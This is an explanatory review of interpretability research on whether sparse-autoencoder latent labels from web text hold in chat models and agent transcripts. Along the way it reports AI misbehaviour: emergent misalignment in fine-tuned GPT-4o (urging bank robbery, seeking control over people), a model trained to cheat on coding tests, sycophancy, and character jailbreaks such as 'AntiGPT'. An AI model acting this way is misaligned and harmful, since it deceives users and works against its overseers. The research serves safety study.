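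The small overlap is also weaker evidence of repurposing than it appears, because the model and the formatting changed together. The researchers gave the chat model its usual template, but gave the base model the plain instruction followed by a line break. A template can change which latents fire even when the model stays the same. Running the base model with the template, or the chat model without it, would show how much of the difference comes from fine-tuning. The cosine comparison is also biased towards the chat model, because the target direction came from that model's activations with the template.

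#### Where the two accounts conflict

The two accounts are largely about different things, so both can be true. The dictionary can be missing a concept, in that it has no single latent for a harmful request, while the model repurposes directions it already had by using them in new contexts. The Gemma results even support the claim that something is missing, because no small group of web-text latents came close to the refusal direction.

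Galichin and colleagues say that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts rather than learning new ones, but their best fit leaves 74% of the squared length unexplained. There are at least three possible explanations for the remainder. It could be spread over web-text latents outside the 64. It could be a direction that the base model already had but the dictionary never learned, as seems to have happened with Qwen. Or fine-tuning could have created it, which is the only one of the three that would contradict their claim.

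Reconstructing the direction with all 65,536 latents would show how much of it the dictionary can express. Training another dictionary on the base Gemma model with chat text would then show whether the rest was already in the base model. The Qwen experiment suggests it could have been, but Gemma may differ from Qwen.

When a concept is missing, the reader sees only broader or unrelated labels, such as "mentions of harm", whereas a repurposed latent has a specific label that may now be wrong. Galichin's team do not describe what their 64 latents respond to on web pages. If many of them respond to weapons or crime, their labels would still be roughly right on harmful requests, but the labels would mislead if the latents respond to something unrelated.

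### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Refusal is one concept that researchers already knew to look for. Crosscoders are a way to search for others without choosing them in advance. A crosscoder reads the activations of a base model and a chat model on the same token and describes both with one list of latents. Each latent $j$ has a single activation but two decoder directions, one for each model:

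$$\hat{x}^{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{x}^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

A latent for a concept that exists only in the chat model does not help reconstruct the base model, so training should shrink its base direction, $d_j^{base}$, to almost zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of a latent's base and chat directions. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its base direction is less than about a fifth as long as its chat direction, and shared if the two lengths are similar.

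The first crosscoder to compare a base model with its chat version used a million latents to compare the two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet. Between four and five thousand latents seemed exclusive to each version, but most had no obvious meaning. Minder's team repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web pages and LMSYS chats. They found 3,176 latents out of 73,728 that appeared to be chat-only, but then showed that most of these were not specific to the chat model.

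#### How a penalty creates false differences

The cause was the penalty that keeps the number of active latents low. In the original crosscoder, the penalty for each latent is its activation times the combined length of its two directions, $f_j(\|d_j^{base}\| + \|d_j^{chat}\|)$. This can make a shared concept look exclusive in two ways.

In what Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a concept that is present in the base model but weaker there. Suppose that a concept has strength $a$ in one of the models and that the latent contributes an amount $c$ to that model's reconstruction. With a squared error and a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit, training minimises

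$$(a-c)^2 + \lambda c, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

If $\lambda$ is 2 and the concept has strength 5 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, the latent contributes 4 to the chat model and nothing to the base model. The latent then looks chat-only, although the base model has the concept too.

The other way, latent decoupling, splits one shared concept between two latents. A shared latent that fires at strength 3, with a direction of length 1 for each model, adds $3 \times (1+1) = 6$ to the penalty. Two latents that each fire at strength 3, with a direction of length 1 for only one model each, add $3 + 3 = 6$. The penalty is the same either way, so the crosscoder may learn a base-only latent and a chat-only latent for a concept that both models share.

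To detect these errors, Minder's team measured how much of each chat-only latent was still present in the base model. They looked for it in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where shrinkage would leave it, and in the part that other latents reconstructed, where decoupling would put it. Most of the 3,176 latents failed at least one of these checks.

They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a method that keeps the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, 100 per token on average, and has no penalty on length. With this method, splitting a concept uses up two of those places instead of one. Only 134 latents were chat-only, and most of them passed both checks. More of the new crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-leaning latents passed than in the original crosscoder, so the improvement did not come only from a stricter standard for what counts as chat-only.

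Among the false differences in the original crosscoder, the team found 109 pairs of latents, one base-only and one chat-only, with nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly on different text. The two models seem to represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts, which Galichin and colleagues call drift. A label written from the base model's examples could be broadly right about the concept and still fail to predict when the chat model uses it.

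### The chat concepts that remain

Minder and colleagues read examples for many of the 134 latents, guessed what each one represented and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. The table shows pairs of prompts that distinguish what a latent represents from the topic of the message.

| Latent | Seems to represent | Prompt with a high activation | Prompt with a low activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6583 | The model lacks the information | Asks for the current gold price (52.4) | Asks what determines the gold price (0) |
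| 4622 | The user wants detail | Asks for a detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | Asks for the recipe in one sentence (0) |
| 10925 | The user wants a summary | Asks for a summary of a passage (100.6) | Asks for a critique of the same passage (16.7) |
| 54087 | The user wants a text rewritten | Asks the model to rewrite a question about Bern (68.8) | Asks the question itself (0) |

In every pair, the subject stays the same but the kind of reply the user needs changes. Other latents respond to jokes, to false claims by the user and to questions about the model's own feelings. A dictionary trained on web pages might lack these latents because a page about gold prices, for example, gives plenty of reason to learn a latent for gold but almost none to learn one for whether the reader has access to today's price. These few prompts were chosen to illustrate each latent, so they don't show how reliably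 it fires.

Refusal involved several of the 134 latents. The team tested four of them on a request for bomb-making instructions, a hostile question about men, a statement of dislike for French people and a question about whether sex should hurt.

| Latent | Bomb | Men | French people | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149, harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24613, harmful content | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
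| 20384, stereotypes | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| 7736, sensitive topics in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

A fifth latent, 38009, fires after the model has refused. The refusal direction therefore looks like an average over several concepts, weighted by whichever harmful requests the researchers collected. A dictionary could reconstruct it well and still have no latent for stereotypes, for example. A direction built mostly from requests for dangerous instructions would also be a poor test of whether a dictionary can represent other reasons to refuse.

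#### Are these concepts new?

Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new concept in the chat model from an old one that now fires at different times. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, use refusal as an example of how this confusion could arise. A base model might have a concept for an assistant turning down a request, and after fine-tuning, a similar concept might also fire on the request that led to the refusal. When they simulated small differences like this in synthetic data, the crosscoder learned separate latents for each model.

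They also found that exclusive latents in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated meanings. Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so an exclusive latent has to cover more text to be worth including. To offset this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and penalised them less. Most of the exclusive latents then had a single meaning and concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. The team calls this work preliminary.

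In an earlier version without this change, removing chat transcripts from the training text lowered the number of exclusive latents by only about 20%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Qwen study, where the text made a large difference, because a count doesn't show which concepts disappeared, and many of the exclusive latents already had no clear meaning. Crosscoder studies usually include chats for this reason. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models from different families, uses equal amounts of web and chat text.

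A web-text dictionary can also miss concepts that a crosscoder doesn't list as chat-only. In the Qwen study, the base model had a concept close to refusal that the Pile dictionary lacked, and a crosscoder might well have classified it as shared. The number of unlabeled concepts could therefore be much larger than 134.

The list can also omit concepts that are specific to the chat model, because BatchTopK favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues explain that it prefers a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model to one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Some of the same researchers later trained ordinary dictionaries on the difference between the chat and base activations and found many more chat-specific latents. However, when they searched a base Gemma dictionary for latents that were mainly useful in the chat model, they couldn't interpret the results. This counts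 against the idea that the old latents and their labels are enough to describe what fine-tuning changed, though the researchers thought that template tokens or the dictionary's limited capacity might explain the failure.

Fine-tuning for a single narrow behaviour is even harder to detect. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests crosscoders on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned in this way. Some keep a secret word, for example, and others behave badly after training on harmful examples. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents per token found a relevant latent in five of the ten models, and one with 400 found one in four. A new version, which reserves some latents for differences between the original and fine-tuned models, found one in all ten.

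## Where have latents learned from pretraining text stayed informative in chat models?

A dictionary trained on web text can lack a latent for refusal and still have useful latents for other things that matter in chats. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad examples in one narrow area also behaves badly in unrelated ones. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

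### Ranking latents by how much they changed

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for the cause of this misalignment using a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, trained only on the GPT-4o base model's middle-layer activations on pretraining documents. It applied the dictionary unchanged to chat conversations in fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, so the model, the text and the formatting all differed from those used to train the dictionary.

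The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o, most of them on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers from a single area, such as health or law. Some copies received correct answers, some obviously wrong ones and some subtly wrong ones. Other copies learned from secure or insecure code. The researchers ran each copy on 44 prompts likely to bring out bad behaviour, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent $i$, they computed the change in its average activation over all tokens outside the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions:

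$$\Delta_i = \overline{f}_i^{\,after} - \overline{f}_i^{\,before}$$

A latent's number in this study is its rank by $\Delta_i$, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average increase across nine models trained on obviously wrong advice or insecure code.

Fine-tuning could raise a latent's activation as a side effect, so a high rank doesn't show that the latent causes the behaviour. The researchers therefore steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the 40 that caused the most bad behaviour. They then adjusted the steering strength for each of the 40 so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten most effective. The strongest was latent #10, named "toxic persona". When they turned it up, GPT-4o gave answers like a cartoon villain's, including a request for unlimited control over people's lives when it was offered one wish. Turning it down suppressed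 the bad behaviour in the misaligned models.

Fine-tuning on wrong advice may strengthen latent #10 because making it more active reduces the loss. In another test, adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o lowered the loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice.

The rise in latent #10 perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but this result is partly circular because the ranking had selected latents that rose in many of the same models. Results from models outside the ranking are more convincing. The latent rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or subtly wrong health advice, even though those models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also rose in a copy of the model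 trained to cheat on programming tests, which also scored 0% for misalignment but had become more deceptive in other ways.

However, #10 was not very active in copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on human-written data, even though the grader counted some of their answers as misaligned. The researchers think these models have a different problem, because their misaligned answers appeared together with incoherent ones. This would make sense if #10 represents a particular kind of character rather than bad behaviour in general.

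### From quoted villains to jailbreaks

To interpret #10, the researchers compared the texts that activate it most strongly in WebText, a collection of web pages, and in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The web examples are mostly quotes from morally dubious people. One quotes two German airmen from the Second World War joking about firing at mansions, and another lists prize-winning sexist remarks. The chat examples include a prompt for a career counsellor who ignores ethics and the law, and a request to make an offensive passage more offensive.

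The web pages and chats that activate #10 both contain toxic speech, often from a recognisable character. But the web pages only quote such characters, while many of the chats ask the assistant to become one. These requests are a type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. A label such as "quotes from morally questionable characters" would help a reader understand #10 in a chat, but someone searching the labels for "jailbreak" would not find it.

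The researchers tested the connection on 15,000 real jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary instructions. A language model judged which jailbreaks described a character for the assistant to play. The highest activation of latent #10 separated these prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, so a randomly chosen character jailbreak scored higher than a randomly chosen instruction 96% of the time. It separated them from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. The latent therefore responds much more to the character than to the attempt to get around safety training, as the web examples suggest.

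Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm. The table compares their strongest examples with those of #10.

| Latent | On web pages | In chats | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable people | Character jailbreaks, offensive passages | Widened |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Long passages of satirical bad advice | Requests for toxic or deliberately bad answers, and the answers | Widened beyond sarcasm |
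| #31, sarcasm and satire | Reports of somebody's sarcasm | Instructions to write sarcastically, and the results | Widened |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks in dialogue | Sarcastic prompts and role-played answers | Mostly kept |

The researchers describe the chat examples for #89 as sarcastic too, but some of them don't seem sarcastic. In one, a user sets up a game in which the assistant must give the opposite of a good answer, and the assistant earnestly explains what makes a bad password. The "bad advice" part of the label fits this conversation better than the "sarcastic" part.

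None of the four labels became wrong in chats. The web examples mainly lacked requests, because a web page can be sarcastic or quote a villain but rarely contains instructions to write that way. Similarly, many of the chat-only latents that a crosscoder found in Gemma 2 2B represented the kind of reply a user wanted.

This is stronger evidence for the latents than for labels written in advance. The researchers chose the name "toxic persona" after seeing web pages, chats, jailbreaks, steered answers and the tokens that latent #10 promotes. They also selected these ten latents for their effect on a chat model, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary label would hold on chat text.

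### A latent for explanations that marks the assistant

Chat examples changed the interpretation of another latent much more. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applied the same method to latents that became less active after training on bad advice. The latent whose activity fell most, #-1, fires on web pages with instructions and explanations, and GPT-5 labelled it accordingly. In chats, it fires most strongly at the end of the marker that opens each assistant message, where it is the most active latent in the dictionary.

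Adding latent #-1 back to the misaligned models reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1%. Other latents also reduced misalignment but made the answers less coherent. OpenAI renamed #-1 "assistant persona".

The web label was still fairly accurate about the latent's effect on the output. Turning #-1 up produced clear, neutral, practical advice, and turning it down produced abstract and whimsical answers. But the label failed to predict that the latent is most active on the marker, which contains no explanation.

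It is less certain that #-1 represents the assistant's role. When GPT-4o answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as the user, #-1 ranked only ninth among the latents that were more active in the assistant's answers. The questions stayed the same, but the role and the markers changed together, and the style of the answers probably changed too. A format-swap test would help show whether the latent depends on the role, the marker or the explanatory style.

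### Old latents with new effects

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that ranking latents by their change in activation can miss the ones that matter most for behaviour. They instead had a misaligned model answer the same prompts several times and compared its good and bad answers. For each latent, they estimated how much its direction contributed to an answer:

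$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((x-\bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $g$ is again the slope of the loss with respect to the activation $x$, $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction. The estimate is large when moving the activation along $d_i$ would make the answer more likely and the activation is already further than average in that direction.

One latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", ranked first for both emergent misalignment and a tendency to validate users' beliefs inappropriately. It was also the strongest latent they tested for steering a model towards either problem. GPT-5's description of its top WebText examples was of long political arguments, including emotionally charged commentary, but steering with it produced aggressive answers full of violent rhetoric. A reader who saw only that description would have little reason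 to connect the latent with either problem.

This doesn't show that the label fails to predict when the latent fires in chats. The formula uses the decoder direction but not the encoder, so a latent can rank first without firing.

A latent can also keep its meaning while fine-tuning gives it a new effect. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries trained on a base model to find latents for whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Steering the chat version with these latents made it refuse questions about names it recognised, or invent facts about names it didn't. They suggest that fine-tuning reused an existing name-recognition mechanism to control refusal, much as the drift hypothesis would predict. A label such as "unknown name" could still correctly describe what activates the latent but omit its effect on refusal.

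### The same kinds of characters in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found similar latents in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. Their study is a weaker test of transfer than OpenAI's because their dictionaries' training data included chats. They trained the dictionaries on the chat models, taking about 70% of the tokens from the Pile, 30% from LMSYS and 0.5% from datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Claude labelled each latent from its top eight chat examples and top eight Pile examples, so the labels were also based partly on chats.

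The researchers measured how fine-tuning changed the average activation just before the reply, then found the 200 latents whose decoder directions best matched that change. From these they picked ten per model that seemed relevant to misalignment. One Llama latent fires on prompts that tell the assistant to play an evil character with no restrictions. A Qwen latent fires on fictional villains such as Sauron. Removing the ten latents from one layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers and kept answers coherent, but some misalignment remained.

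Llama latent 33274 shows how even an accurate label could hide a latent's importance in chats. It fires on jailbreaks that ask for an "AntiGPT" that does the opposite of the normal assistant, and on ordinary text about opposites and antonyms. A label based only on web pages might well have been "antonyms", which few people would think to check when looking for jailbreaks.

Fine-tuning with three different random seeds selected mostly the same latents. The three runs shared 145 of their top 200 latents for Llama and 158 for Qwen, whereas three random lists of 200 from 131,072 latents would almost never share even one. All ten selected Llama latents were among the 145. Of the ten selected Qwen latents, five appeared in every run and nine in at least two.

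These runs used the same medical data and dictionaries. They show that fine-tuning changes much the same latents each time, but not that a newly trained dictionary would contain them. Activation of the selected latents also rose in a model trained on good medical advice, though less than in the one trained on bad advice, so a rise alone is weak evidence of bad training data.

Arditi and Chen also compared four dictionaries for Llama that differed in their training text. The one trained only on the Pile yielded substantially fewer relevant latents than those trained on text that included chats, though they consider this result preliminary. OpenAI may have succeeded with pretraining text alone because its dictionary had 16 times as many latents and over 200 times as much training data, so it could learn rarer concepts.

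#### Using labels to predict what a latent does

In a follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested how well labels predict a latent's effect on a chat model. They fine-tuned four chat models on subtly harmful advice and ranked latents by how much their activation changed. They then chose 126 latents whose labels seemed relevant, such as those for jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Steering with 25 of these, about one in five, made aligned models misbehave while remaining coherent.

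Three of the models were also steered with 50 latents each, chosen at random from the same lists of most-changed latents. The table shows the average rate of misaligned answers at each latent's best steering strength.

| Model | Latents chosen with labels | Random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The labels were clearly informative, even though most of the chosen latents had little effect. Some of the advantage may not come from the labels, because the researchers also preferred latents that had changed in several areas of advice. The Gemma 2 result is the most relevant to transfer because the Gemma Scope team trained its dictionaries on pretraining documents. The Llama and Qwen dictionaries were Arditi and Chen's, so finding several of the same latents again was not an independent replication.

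Vetter and colleagues then ran 23 of the effective latents on a million web documents. The strongest latent, from Gemma 3 27B, was labeled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", but the web documents that activated it most were mainly about villainous characters. This matches OpenAI's latent #10, which fires on toxic characters in web text and on requests to play them in chats. Both latents respond to roughly the same concept in web text and chats, although it appears in a different place in the text.

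Fine-tuning never caused clear misalignment when the training data were the top documents for three of the latents, lightly rewritten as replies. But when a language model wrote new questions and answers from the same documents, fine-tuning Gemma 3 on them raised misaligned answers to 10.42%, compared with 3.96% for questions and answers based on random documents. One explanation is that the model already learned about the villain in pretraining, and fine-tuning causes misalignment only when the examples connect the villain with the assistant's own voice. A label such as "villain" can be right in both settings without showing whether the model is describing a villain or acting as one.

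### A latent for invented numbers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers a question or writes a summary using documents supplied with the request. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) looked for latents that fire when the model adds details the documents don't support. It used a sparse autoencoder for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, along with RAGTruth, a collection of such responses in which people have marked the unsupported parts.

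Latent 22790 was one of the most predictive. GPT-5 read 24 examples from RAGTruth, 12 with the strongest activations and 12 spread across the activation range, and described the latent as detecting unsupported numbers and times. For example, it fires on the words "at the age of" when the source gives no age.

The researchers then ran the latent on the first 10,000 conversations in LMSYS and read the strongest examples. One came just before the length of a patient's illness in a summary of a doctor's conversation, and another came just before the name of a month in a German phone bill summary. They concluded that the description held.

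Unlike most uses of labels, this check started with a description from one narrow task and tested it on LMSYS, which the researchers identify as the dictionary's own training corpus. The result suggests that a label can hold across different kinds of assistant text, but the check didn't test whether a label written from web pages holds in chats. Reading only the strongest examples also can't show how often the latent fires on correct numbers.

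Xiong and colleagues tested the description's accuracy on 24 held-out cases from RAGTruth, not LMSYS. GPT-5 used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire in each case, and its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.67. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.37 to 0.85. The test was also easier than predicting activations on ordinary text, because a third of the cases were among the latent's strongest and GPT-5 could see which three tokens in each case had activated the latent most.

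When the researchers increased latent 22790 just before an unsupported age, the model wrote "an unspecified age" instead of a number. When they set the latent to zero, the model invented an age. A reader might not expect this from the latent's description. The latent may therefore represent a detail's lack of support rather than a tendency to invent one, although the researchers show only two such examples.

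The description may also hold only when there is a source document. The researchers tested this on latent 37877, which has a similar description. In one example, its activation on an unsupported temperature fell when they edited the source to agree with the answer, as the description predicts. It also fell when they removed the source, even though the temperature was still wrong. If latent 22790 behaves the same way, it could fail to activate on many invented numbers in ordinary chats, which usually have no source document.

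## Do labels hold on tool calls and agent transcripts?

We found no direct test of labels on agents, which are language models that work in steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Such a test would run the dictionary on tool-use transcripts and score how well labels written from web pages predict where each latent fires. The closest evidence comes from researchers who used labelled latents on agent transcripts for other purposes, mostly to predict or explain what the agent did.

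### What an agent transcript contains

An agent transcript usually opens with a system prompt and tool schemas, which describe each tool and the inputs it accepts. After the user sets a task, the model writes reasoning, messages and tool calls. The tool calls follow a fixed format, such as a function name with arguments. Each tool's output then goes into the transcript, and the model takes its next step.

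*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. The agents have tools to look up the board, list legal moves, message other players, keep a diary, submit orders and end a phase. The transcript of one game is about 50,000 tokens long, whereas the labels for Llama Scope came from 128-token passages.

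The same latent can fire in any part of a transcript. Suppose, to invent an example, that a latent has the label "deleting files".

| Part of the transcript | Who wrote it | Why the latent might fire |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | A rule forbids deleting files |
| Tool schema | Developer | One of the tools can delete files |
| Task | User | The user asks how to undo a deletion |
| Returned data | Tool | A log records a deletion from last year |
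| Reasoning | Model | The model considers deleting a file and decides against it |
| Tool call | Model | The model deletes a file |

The label is accurate in every row, but the model deletes a file in only one of them.

A model computes activations the same way for text it reads and text it writes, so the two can differ only through the context, which includes the control tokens that show whose turn it is. Some latents may depend on that context, but examples from web pages can't show which ones, because the model wrote none of those pages. Training a model to use tools can also change which latents fire, as Chopra's 50-example run showed.

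### Predicting tool calls from latents

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes to predict, just before each step, whether an agent needs a tool and how risky its next call will be. They used GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. The training steps came from Nvidia's Nemotron function-calling dataset, which includes the correct next action for each step.

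For every step, they cut the transcript off before the model's output, averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens and ran that average through dictionaries at several layers. With $z$ as the resulting list of latent strengths, the tool-need probe computes

$$p(\text{tool needed}) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

where $\sigma$ here turns any number into a probability, and $w$ holds the weights that the probe learns. It used 200 latents for GPT-OSS and 2,000 for Gemma. The risk probes used 1,000 each and sorted calls into three tiers based on keywords. Searches and lookups count as low risk, creating a file as medium, and changing a password, sending an email or running a shell command as high.

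Tatsat and Shater tested the probes on held-out Nemotron steps and then, without retraining, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with a different format. They also trained probes on the raw activations. The last column below is calculated from counts and rates in the paper.

| Test | Model | Probe on latents | Probe on raw activations | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
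| Tool need, Nemotron | GPT-OSS | 75.3% | 81.8% | 52% |
| Tool need, Nemotron | Gemma | 71.4% | 81.0% | 51% |
| Risk, Nemotron | GPT-OSS | 90.3% | 94.0% | 89% |
| Risk, Nemotron | Gemma | 88.5% | 96.3% | 87% |
| Tool need, Berkeley | GPT-OSS | 87.6% | 84.7% | About 88% |
| Tool need, Berkeley | Gemma | 77.7% | 81.9% | About 88% |
| Risk, Berkeley | GPT-OSS | 46.6% | 52.2% | Unknown |
| Risk, Berkeley | Gemma | 43.7% | 52.9% | Unknown |

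On the held-out steps, the latents clearly helped predict whether a tool was needed, but Tatsat and Shater report that a probe on the raw activations predicted it better. They keep the latents because people can inspect them.

The risk accuracies are high mainly because most calls are low-risk. Macro-F1, which gives each tier equal weight, is more informative. The probes on latents scored 0.70 for GPT-OSS and 0.67 for Gemma, compared with 0.80 and 0.86 for the raw probes and 0.31 for always answering "low". (The paper's main results table gives 0.64 and 0.62 for the latents, but its counts match the higher figures.)

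The Berkeley scores for tool need look like good transfer until one works out how often the benchmark requires a tool. GPT-OSS itself chose correctly between calling and not calling on 83.6% of steps. It missed 10.8% of the calls it needed to make and made a call on 56.3% of the steps that needed none. If $t$ is the share of steps that needed a tool, then

$$0.892\,t + 0.437\,(1-t) = 0.836, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t \approx 0.88$$

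The share is the same in Gemma's figures. A probe that always answered "tool needed" would therefore have matched the GPT-OSS probe and beaten the Gemma one. The probes may still have detected something useful, but these agreement rates aren't evidence of it. In one trading episode, the GPT-OSS risk probe rated all five steps high-risk, although only one was.

### The labels behind the predictions

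Tatsat and Shater list the labels of five leading latents for each probe.

| Prediction | GPT-OSS | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | Four about numbers or measurements, one about legal and formal language | Two about numbers, one each about common words, professional training, and nouns such as projects and systems |
| How risky is the call? | One each about passwords, notable figures, motivation, legal language and measurements | All five about passwords, accounts or logging in |

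Gemma's five risk labels make sense, because several of the high-risk tools register users or change passwords, and the text before such a call would often mention accounts. All five would be unlikely to fit if the labels had lost their meaning on tool traces. This is mild evidence that the labels hold, but for a concept with very distinctive vocabulary.

The tool-need labels are harder to interpret, since none of them mentions tools, requests or missing information. Numbers might raise the predicted need for a tool, because questions about figures often need a lookup, or lower it, because a transcript that ends in figures already contains the answer. Tatsat and Shater don't report whether each latent raises or lowers the prediction. In one financial trace, the predicted need was 0.85 when the user asked about upcoming share listings and 0.25 at the next step. They conclude that the probe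 follows the need for fresh information. It could also be responding to whether the last 32 tokens look like a question, which would be another case of latents reacting to layout.

The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the labels hold, because the probe never uses them. It learns its own weights from the latents' activity, so shuffling the labels wouldn't change its score. In the ablation test, setting the ten leading latents to zero flipped four of ten decisions by the GPT-OSS probe. This shows that the probe relies on those latents, but not that their labels are right or that GPT-OSS uses the latents to choose its actions. Tatsat and Shater treat the labels as brief anchors for a reader, not as definitive names.

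#### Averaging before encoding

The labels describe latents on single tokens, but the probes read latents computed from an average of 32. Before its threshold, a latent's value $u_i$ is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so its value for the average activation $\bar{h}$ is the average of its values on the separate tokens:

$$u_i(\bar{h}) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{t=1}^{32} u_i(h_t)$$

Averaging a latent's values across tokens before applying its threshold hides latents that respond strongly to one telling word and favours those that respond weakly to a whole passage. For example, a latent with a threshold of 2 doesn't fire if its value is 20 on the word "password" and 0 on the other 31 tokens, because the average is about 0.6. It fires if its value is 3 on every token. This could be one reason why so many of the leading labels are as general as "numbers" or "formal language".

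It also makes the labels less applicable, because the probe depends on latents with a steady level of activity, and the top-activating examples describe those latents badly. The dictionaries also learned to reconstruct activations from single tokens, so a blend of activations from 32 tokens is an unfamiliar input even when the text hasn't changed.

#### Where the labels came from

It is doubtful that this study tests web-text labels. To make the dictionaries for the Gemma 3 chat models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, took dictionaries trained on pretraining text and fine-tuned them on Gemma's replies to user prompts from two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant. Neuronpedia takes its examples for the chat model's layer 53 dictionary from 238,145 prompts in the same collections. Layer 53 is one of the two layers that supplied Gemma's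 leading latents. However, Tatsat and Shater name their Gemma dictionaries only as Gemma Scope, so they may have used the base-model versions, for which Neuronpedia uses a different dataset.

This study describes the GPT-OSS dictionaries it uses only as public. Their layers match those of a set by Andy Arditi. According to Neuronpedia's *fall update*, the pages for that set show top examples from both chat and other text. The labels in this study therefore probably come from a mixture of sources, and neither the Gemma Scope 2 paper nor Neuronpedia mentions tool traces among them.

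Some labels for these dictionaries are unreliable even before anyone applies them to new text. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one GPT-OSS latent at layer 11, each written by a different small GPT-5 model using the same method. One describes the marker that starts a document, and the other describes phrases about discovering a long-lost art masterpiece. For a latent in the base version of Gemma 3 27B, one model wrote both "question marks and parentheses" and "tailored advice for conversations" using the same method.

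Neuronpedia labels a latent at layer 23 of GPT-OSS "Numerical and technical data" and gives no score. This label might be misleading on agent transcripts. The tokens the latent promotes include "usr" and "fs", which are common in file paths and system commands. If it also fires on paths, it would activate constantly while an agent searched a disk, and the label would suggest that the agent was handling numbers. None of these three latents is among the leading ones in the tool-use study, so they provide little evidence of how common such problems are.

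### Descriptions written from the agent's own text

Yan and colleagues didn't use old labels. They trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy by reinforcement learning, which has the model play many games and strengthens the behavior that earns more reward. They fed 900 of the game transcripts to the chat version of Gemma 3 27B and recorded the activations of the roughly 262,000 latents in a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary. The latents therefore describe how Gemma represents the text, and can't show anything about Qwen beyond what is in the text it wrote.

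The team kept only activations on the agent's own turns, leaving out the system prompt, game updates and tool call results. This excludes, for example, a threat latent's activations on threats the agent received. Some ambiguity remains, because the agent may also quote a threat or plan one in its reasoning.

A language model read examples from the games for latents whose activity rose or fell over training, and wrote new descriptions of those latents. It separated the words that activated a latent from the situations in which those words appeared, and it grouped similar latents. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that the agent adopts an imperial persona more often as training goes on.

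To test a hypothesis, the team showed three language models two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the models' answers.

| Source of the hypotheses | Tested | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of latents | 29 | 26 |
| Single latents | 20 | 9 |
| Summaries of the transcripts by a language model | 14 | 3 |

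These numbers aren't error rates for labels. An accurate description could still fail, because the behaviour also has to change during training and show up in a short excerpt. A description could also pass too easily, since one excerpt in each pair came from text where the latent fired strongly. But when the team drew both excerpts at random, the average gain for hypotheses from latents hardly changed (7 points instead of 8).

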